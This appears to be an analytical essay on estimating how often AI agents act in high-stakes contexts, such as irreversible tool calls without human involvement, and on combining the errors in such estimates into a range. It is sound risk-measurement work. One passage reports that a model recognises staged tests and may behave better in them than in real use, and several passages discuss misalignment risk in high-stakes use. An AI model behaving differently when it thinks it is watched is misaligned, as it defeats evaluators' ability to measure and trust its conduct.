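The share of interactions with moderate or severe disempowerment potential (the potential to distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions) rose between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June. High-risk topics became more common over this period, but the rates also rose within those topics, so a change in topics can't be the whole explanation.

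A change in who gives feedback still could be. Suppose 1% of 100,000 conversations have disempowerment potential, and users rate 50 of those 1,000 and 950 of the rest. Such conversations are then 5% of the feedback. Now suppose the model improves and makes fewer basic mistakes, so users rate only 475 of the rest. The share in the feedback rises to 9.5%, although the true frequency is still 1%. In general,

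odds in the feedback = true odds × (rating rate for these conversations ÷ rating rate for other conversations)

The odds of a high-stakes conversation are the number of high-stakes conversations divided by the number of others. A trend in user feedback can come from a change in these odds or in users' rating habits, and the feedback alone can't be used to tell which. Splitting the data by topic doesn't help if rating habits changed within each topic.

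Sharma and colleagues suggest this possibility and others, such as users becoming more comfortable disclosing that they are vulnerable. The increase roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it took place over several months, so they don't attribute it to the models alone. They also found that users gave conversations with disempowerment potential a thumbs up more often than average, so anything that encouraged satisfied users to give more ratings could also have raised the share.

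The feedback series is weak evidence about how common these conversations became, but the researchers applied the same classifiers to every month, so a change of classifier can't explain the trend. A provider could get a much better series by labelling a random sample every month, before it deletes the conversations, and keeping only the totals. If it later changed its classifier, it could run both versions on the same month's sample to measure the difference.

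### How quickly an estimate ages

If a frequency changes by a constant proportion g each month, an estimate that is t months old is wrong by a factor of (1 + g)ᵗ. Anthropic's figure of 0.8% for irreversible tool calls has a random error of about 2% of its value. If the true frequency grew by 5% a month, the error from the figure being out of date would exceed the random error after about two weeks, and the true frequency would be 1.24% after nine months.

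Some kinds of use have grown much faster than that. Anthropic's *Economic Index report* (March 2026) compares samples from November 2025 and February 2026. Automated trading and market operations at least doubled their share of traffic on Anthropic's programming interface in those three months, which is growth of at least 26% a month. Anthropic singled out this use because of its rapid growth, so its growth rate over a longer period is probably lower.

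Counts can go out of date even faster. According to Huxiu's *OpenAI Codex活跃用户破2000万，Claude Code增速放缓* (2026), OpenAI reported 10 million weekly users of Codex and its related work agent in July 2026 and 20 million in August. If each user's habits stayed the same, a July count of high-stakes sessions would have been half the true number in August. A third-party tracker recorded only 20.8% growth for Codex over the four weeks to August 10, so the growth rate needed to update the count is also uncertain.

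Usage also varies with the calendar. Coursework fell from 19% to 12% of Claude.ai conversations between November and February, partly because students in some countries were on holiday. Anthropic's June 2026 edition of the same index found that work requests fall at weekends and tax questions surge around filing deadlines. Agents that make payments may be busiest at the end of a month or financial year, and a one-week sample could easily miss those peaks.

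A product change can suddenly make an estimate out of date. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands without approval. In August, Anthropic made an automatic reviewer the default. The reviewer ignores the broadest of these rules, so having such a rule no longer indicates the same level of supervision.

### Later measurements that are nearly comparable

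Repeating a study with the same method is the most direct way to update it, but few researchers have done so. Anthropic said in February that it planned to extend its autonomy analysis. Its June study of coding sessions measured actions per prompt and who made the decisions, so it doesn't continue the turn-length series. But Anthropic did find that fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% of sessions between October 2025 and April 2026, while operating software, which includes deploying and configuring it, rose from 14% to 21%. Operating software is more likely to involve access to live systems, so high-stakes sessions may have become more common even if each kind of work stayed as risky as before.

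Jellyfish Research's 94 minutes is not a continuation of Anthropic's 45, because its data come from different customers and its measure includes idle time. One agent ran for over three hours because it was waiting for an automated build and test process. The method also adds a minute to every turn, so its median of one minute is the lowest value possible and can't be compared with Anthropic's 45 seconds.

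Two studies of GitHub projects come closer to repeating the same measurement. *Agentic Much?* (2026) looked for traces of coding agents in 128,018 projects and estimated that 22% to 29% had adopted them. *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026) applied the same method to projects created after August 29, 2025, and found a rate more than twice as high. But the populations differ, and people starting a project can choose new tools more easily than people maintaining an old one. The second study also required projects to have at least 100 commits (saved changes) and 5,000 lines of code. Agents help a young project reach those thresholds quickly, which may have raised the rate further. The result is good evidence that new projects often use agents, but it doesn't show that adoption doubled among existing ones.

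### Extending a growth curve

Extending an old trend can give misleading estimates when no newer measurement exists. The longest Claude Code turns went from about 25 to 45 minutes in three months. They would reach about six and a half hours by December 2026 if they kept growing by the same proportion, but only about two hours if they grew by the same number of minutes each month. Both projections fit the two figures equally well, and both fail to account for the decline that began within weeks.

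In June, the share of Claude Code users with a rule allowing shell commands was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. At that pace, it would pass 100% in about a year. Growth has to slow before then, but the trend so far doesn't show when.

Claude Code's growth slowed abruptly. Huxiu reports that its annualised revenue rose from about $2.5 billion in February 2026 to over $14 billion in June, or more than 50% a month. On the tracker's measure, it grew only 5.2% in the four weeks to August 10. The tracker doesn't measure revenue, but that probably doesn't fully explain such a large gap between the growth rates. Huxiu suggests that the product had already reached most of the developers who were easiest to win over.

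Even a forecast based on several measurements can change a lot when one more is added. In its January report, Anthropic estimated that Claude use per person would become roughly equal across US states in two to five years. The March edition added one more sample and raised the estimate to between five and nine years.

Applying a range of growth rates to an old estimate of high-stakes use is safer than extending one curve. If the frequency could have changed by between −5% and +10% a month, then after nine months it would be between 0.63 and 2.4 times the original figure. Estimating the number of high-stakes uses, rather than their share of all use, also requires a range for the growth in total use.

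## Combining the errors into one range

An estimate of high-stakes use can have errors in its labels, coverage and date at the same time, so readers need to know how much the combined errors could change it. In Anthropic's sample of tool calls, for example, roughly 0.2% were irreversible and had no human involved, assuming irreversible calls lack a human as often as other calls do. Whether such calls are also rare worldwide depends on how large these errors are.

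### The argument in four premises

The inference depends on four premises:

1. The labels are right. This is moderately strong, although Claude sometimes saw a human where there was none and can't tell a test from live work.
2. The unit fits the question. This is strong if the question is about actions, and weak if it is about companies or deployments.
3. The sample resembles the rest of AI use. This is weak, because all the calls went to one provider and nearly half were for software engineering.
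4. The period resembles the future. This is also weak, because the calls date from late 2025 and early 2026 and agent use has grown quickly since.

The conclusion can hold even if a premise is false. For example, if Claude counted many tests as real actions, real cases are even rarer than they seem. Asking how far each error could move the figure is therefore more useful than asking whether each premise is exactly true.

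### One estimate from start to finish

The quantity to estimate is the worldwide share of agent tool calls in December 2026 that are irreversible and have no human involved. The starting estimate is 0.8% × 27% ≈ 0.22%.

Each source of error gets a factor. A factor of 2 means that if this were the only source of error, there would be a 95% chance that the true value is between half and twice the estimate.

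| Source of error | Factor | What the factor allows for |
|---|---|---|
| Random error | 1.02 | The luck of the draw in a sample of nearly a million calls |
| Joint frequency | 2 | Irreversible calls lack a human 13.5% to 54% of the time, instead of 27% |
| Labels | 2 | Half of the apparent cases are tests, or Claude missed as many cases as it found |
| Coverage | 5 | Agents on other companies' models and on private machines do different work |
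| Time | 2 | The frequency has risen or fallen by about 7% a month for ten months |

The factor of 1.02 comes from a formula. The other four factors are judgements, and another person could reasonably choose different values. There is no factor for the choice of unit because the question is already about tool calls. Someone who wants the share of deployments needs a separate estimate rather than a wider range.

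Errors that multiply become errors that add once we take logarithms. If they are independent, their variances add too, so the combined factor F is given by

ln F = √[(ln 1.02)² + (ln 2)² + (ln 2)² + (ln 5)² + (ln 2)²] ≈ √(0.0004 + 0.48 + 0.48 + 2.59 + 0.48) ≈ 2.01

and F is about 7.4. The range therefore runs from 0.03% to 1.6%, and its upper end is about 55 times its lower end.

Coverage contributes 64% of the sum under the square root, and random error contributes 0.01%. Even if Anthropic removed the random error by labeling every call it handled in those months, F would fall by less than 0.001 and the range would look the same.

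The lower end of the range is probably too low. If the sampled traffic were 20% of the world's tool calls, the worldwide frequency could be five times lower than in the sample only if these calls never happened anywhere else. It would be five times higher if they were six times as common elsewhere as in the sample, which is easier to believe. Using a coverage factor of 2 on the low side raises the lower end to 0.05%.

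### Other judgements and correlated errors

The next table repeats the sum with other choices, keeping the same starting point.

| Version | Combined factor | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Original factors | 7.4 | 0.029% to 1.6% |
| Joint frequency known exactly | 6.6 | 0.033% to 1.4% |
| Coverage known exactly | 3.3 | 0.065% to 0.72% |
| Smaller judgements (2 for coverage, 1.5 for the rest) | 2.7 | 0.081% to 0.58% |
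| Larger judgements (10 for coverage, 3 for the rest) | 19.8 | 0.011% to 4.3% |
| Original factors, with correlations of 0.5 between the four judged errors | 19.5 | 0.011% to 4.2% |

Errors are correlated when they have a common cause. For example, if agents are spreading quickly from software into finance, other providers' traffic may already be riskier than Anthropic's sample, and traffic this December may be riskier than last winter's. Each pair of factors a and b with correlation ρ adds 2ρ × ln a × ln b under the square root. If only coverage and time are correlated, a correlation of 0.5 raises the combined factor from 7.4 to 9.7, while a correlation of −0.5 lowers it to 5.5 because the two errors then tend to cancel.

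There is little data for choosing the factors, but Williams and colleagues measured something similar when they checked their forecasts of ChatGPT's misbehaviour. Most forecasts were within a factor of 2 to 5 of the real rates. The average error was a factor of 1.75 when they started from recent OpenAI conversations and 2.44 when they started from WildChat, whose conversations date from 2023 and 2024. Using older conversations from a different group of users increased the error surprisingly little, which suggests that a coverage factor of 5 may be generous. But these were chats with one company's models, and the factors in the table are meant to cover 95% of cases, so they have to allow for errors well above the average. The worst GPT-5.4 forecast was off by a factor of 21.

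For safety analysis of industrial equipment, *Propagation of Uncertainty in Risk Analysis and Safety Integrity Level Composition* (2015) suggests a rule of thumb of allowing about 50% more uncertainty for the first multiplication or addition and about 30% more for each further one. Multiplying independent, equally uncertain factors increases the uncertainty on a logarithmic scale, compared with a single factor, by 41% for two factors, 73% for three and 100% for four. Four such factors, each uncertain by a factor of √10 (about 3.2), therefore give a result uncertain by a factor of 10.

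### Multiplying the upper limits

Multiplying the five factors gives about 41 and a cautious upper limit of 8.8%, because it assumes every error is at its upper limit at once. Each error has a 2.5% chance of exceeding its own limit, but if the errors are independent, their product has only about a 1 in 7,000 chance of exceeding 41.

Multiplying the upper percentiles of several independent quantities gives a higher percentile of the result than intended, an effect Bogen (1994) calls "creeping safety" in *A Note on Compounded Conservatism*. *The magnitude of compounding conservatisms in Superfund risk assessments* makes a related complaint about the rules for cleaning up polluted land in the United States. It argues that officials' guidance on calculating exposure distorted their own decision about what share of people could exceed the cancer risk goal.

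The opposite mistake is to assume independence without evidence. *Conservative Uncertainty Propagation in Environmental Risk Assessments* (1995) warns that simulations can be too optimistic when the correlations between inputs are unknown, and recommends calculating limits that hold whatever those correlations are. In this example, the true value can exceed 8.8% only if at least one of the five errors exceeds its limit. The chance of that is at most 5 × 2.5% = 12.5%, however the errors are related. So 8.8% is an extremely cautious limit if the errors are independent, but if nothing is known about their correlations, the guaranteed confidence is only 87.5%.

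### From contexts to misbehaviour

Uncertainty about how often these contexts occur carries over into any estimate of misbehaviour in them. If a model makes a billion tool calls a year and misbehaves in 1 of every 1,000 calls that are irreversible and have no human involved, the central estimate is about 2,200 misbehaviours a year. If testers know the propensity rate to within a factor of 3, the combined uncertainty is a factor of 9.9, which gives a range of 220 to 21,000. Even if they knew the propensity rate exactly, the range would still be 290 to 16,000.

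The propensity rate can be more uncertain than the frequency. Most of Jones and colleagues' forecasts of a model's worst response were within a factor of ten, but some were so far off that the average error, on a logarithmic scale, was a factor of about 50. If the propensity rate were uncertain by a factor of 50, the combined estimate would be uncertain by a factor of about 81, and better testing would narrow that range far more than better usage data.

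The central estimate of 2,200 is also lower than the average of the possible values, because the range extends much further above it than below it on a linear scale. If the errors are log-normal, the average is about 4,300, nearly twice the central estimate. The average is the appropriate figure for the expected number of misbehaviours.

### When propensity depends on how rare the context is

These calculations use a propensity rate for exactly the contexts being counted. Testers often have only an average over several kinds of context, which can be far higher or lower than the rate in real use.

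In a hypothetical set of one million irreversible calls made without a human involved, 990,000 send emails to customers and 10,000 make payments. A tester runs the same number of tests on each kind and averages the results. The table compares a model that misbehaves more on payments than on emails with one that misbehaves less on payments.

| | Calls | Rate, model A | Misbehaviours, A | Rate, model B | Misbehaviours, B |
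|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails | 990,000 | 0.01% | 99 | 1% | 9,900 |
| Payments | 10,000 | 1% | 100 | 0.01% | 1 |
| True total | 1,000,000 | | 199 | | 9,901 |
| Average rate × all calls | 1,000,000 | 0.505% | 5,050 | 0.505% | 5,050 |

The two models have the same average test result. The simple product overstates model A's misbehaviour about 25-fold and understates model B's by almost half. With K kinds of context, the correct rate is

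Σ fₖrₖ = (simple average of the rates) + K × (covariance of f and r)

The covariance is negative when a model misbehaves more in rarer contexts, so leaving it out makes the estimate too high.

Weighting by real use gives the right total but can still mislead. Model A's weighted average is about 0.02%. Applying that rate to the 10,000 payments gives an estimate of two bad ones, when there are 100. Keeping each kind of context separate, as in an operational profile, is safer, though differences within a kind can still matter. Jones and colleagues note that much of the risk often comes from the few queries most likely to cause bad behaviour.

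Staging the rare context in a test may also change the measured propensity rate. Williams and colleagues had a model guess whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts in every group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. A model that recognises a staged payment as a test may behave better than it would with a real one. The measured rate would then be too low in the contexts where testers rely most on staging.

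### Published calculations

Few published assessments multiply test results by how often people create the situation being tested. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety tests and found that 79% mainly or only report the share of passes and failures. They propose multiplying the failure rate for each category of query by that category's share of real queries. They illustrate this by combining test results for Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, with frequencies from WildChat.

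| Category | Requests the model didn't refuse | Share of WildChat queries | Product, per 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 2.2% | 0.05% | 1 |
| Hate and toxicity | 4.9% | 0.14% | 7 |
| Violence and extremism | 15.2% | 0.79% | 120 |
| Sexual content | 19.4% | 5.93% | 1,150 |

The failure rates differ by a factor of nine, and the products by a factor of about a thousand. The method assumes that the test's requests resemble real users' requests, which is doubtful because test designers often write unusually difficult ones. Yu and colleagues say that WildChat is a biased sample and that they aim to show a pattern, not to estimate risk precisely.

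They also estimate the cost of copyright claims for a platform with 1,000 daily users. They multiply 3.65 million queries a year by rough values for the share that try to get around the model's rules (1%), the model's failure rate (1%), the chance that a failure leads to a lawsuit or payment (0.1%) and a typical award ($31,600). The result is about $10,000 a year. The 1% share of rule-evading queries covers all topics because they had no figure for copyright alone.

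The award is the part of Yu and colleagues' calculation most likely to mislead. Awards in their data mostly lie between $345 and $2.9 million. They chose the midpoint on a logarithmic scale, $31,600, to represent typical conditions, but an expected cost requires the average award. If awards are log-normal, the average is about 13 times higher, which raises the expected cost to about $130,000.

Other work handles parts of the problem. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies failure rates by query volume and repeats the calculation under three definitions of failure to show how the definition affects the result. The narrowest definition counts only harmful replies, and the broadest counts any reply that is harmful, isn't a refusal or is gibberish. But the result is a forecast for a real service only if the volume counts queries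 like those in the test. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) links the steps of a cyberattack in a network of probabilities, draws random values for each step, and examines how much each step contributes to the uncertainty. This kind of simulation can handle lopsided ranges, which the square-root formula can't.

Anthropic's risk assessments mostly use words instead of numbers. The *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) avoids needing a frequency by concentrating on Anthropic itself and major governments, where the company's model probably has the most powerful access. It finds strong reassurance against harms that require a long, undetected effort, but less against harms from a single action. Frequency matters most for single-action harms, because each high-stakes use is another chance for one to happen.

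Anthropic's August 2026 report goes further towards a formula. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains that the report splits risk into types of misalignment and treats each as a product of three terms: the probability that the misalignment occurs, the expected harm if it does, and the share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. The report rates these terms at levels such as "low" and "very low". Anthropic also argues that use by outside customers is less of a risk, partly because there is less of it. A figure would let readers check that claim about frequency. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company raised its overall rating for misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low". Without numbers, outsiders can't tell whether that means twice the risk or a hundred times.

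### Whether such wide ranges are useful

The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, accepts that total risk equals the sum of expected harms but doubts that the equation helps: "I don't know how to do that, or how to use it". The worked example gives some support to this view. If a company's agents make a million calls a day and each reviewer can check 200, the company would need between 2 and 80 people to review every irreversible call that had no human involved, which is too wide a range for planning a team.

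A deeper objection is that the calculation may give false assurance. Yu and colleagues cite Dobbe's argument that adding up probabilities works better for component failures than for AI systems, where harm comes from complex interactions between people, software and institutions. They reply that nuclear power and aviation have the same difficulty. Engineers in those fields use such estimates to compare orders of magnitude, find the largest contributors to risk and set conservative limits. They then add safety margins and other kinds of analysis.

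Many decisions depend on only one end of the range. If automatic logging of irreversible calls is worthwhile whenever more than 0.01% of calls lack a human, it is still justified under the larger judgements in the table, but only narrowly, because their lower end is 0.011%. For a one-sided limit at 95% confidence, the original factor of 7.4 falls to 5.4, so the frequency is at least 0.04%. The range doesn't settle whether to adopt a policy that makes sense only above 0.5%, because 0.5% is well inside it.

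In that case, ranking the errors shows what to measure next. Coverage is the largest contributor under all three sets of judgements in the table, at between about half and two-thirds of the total, but this is because each set judges coverage to be the largest error. Someone who trusted the sample and doubted the labels would get a different ranking.

Rankings based on measured errors are more convincing. Williams and colleagues found that mismatches between their simulation and the live product caused most of their largest errors. With a perfect simulation, the worst error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. They concluded that they should fix the simulation before looking for more representative conversations.

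A ranking can also stay nearly the same when the estimates it is based on change. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (2025) adjusts reports of attacks for how widely people use each AI model, which it estimates from three kinds of download count and from citations. Leaving out any one of these four measures moved the top five models by at most one place. However, none of the four is a direct count of use, so this check can't reveal an error they all share.

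*Science and Decisions*, a US National Academies report on environmental and health risks, found no guidelines on how detailed an uncertainty analysis should be. A reasonable rule is to start with rough factors like those in the worked example and refine only the ones that could change the decision. For the logging policy, there may be no such factors. For a policy with a threshold of 0.5%, the factor to refine is probably coverage, and a second provider's figures would help more than another million calls from the first.
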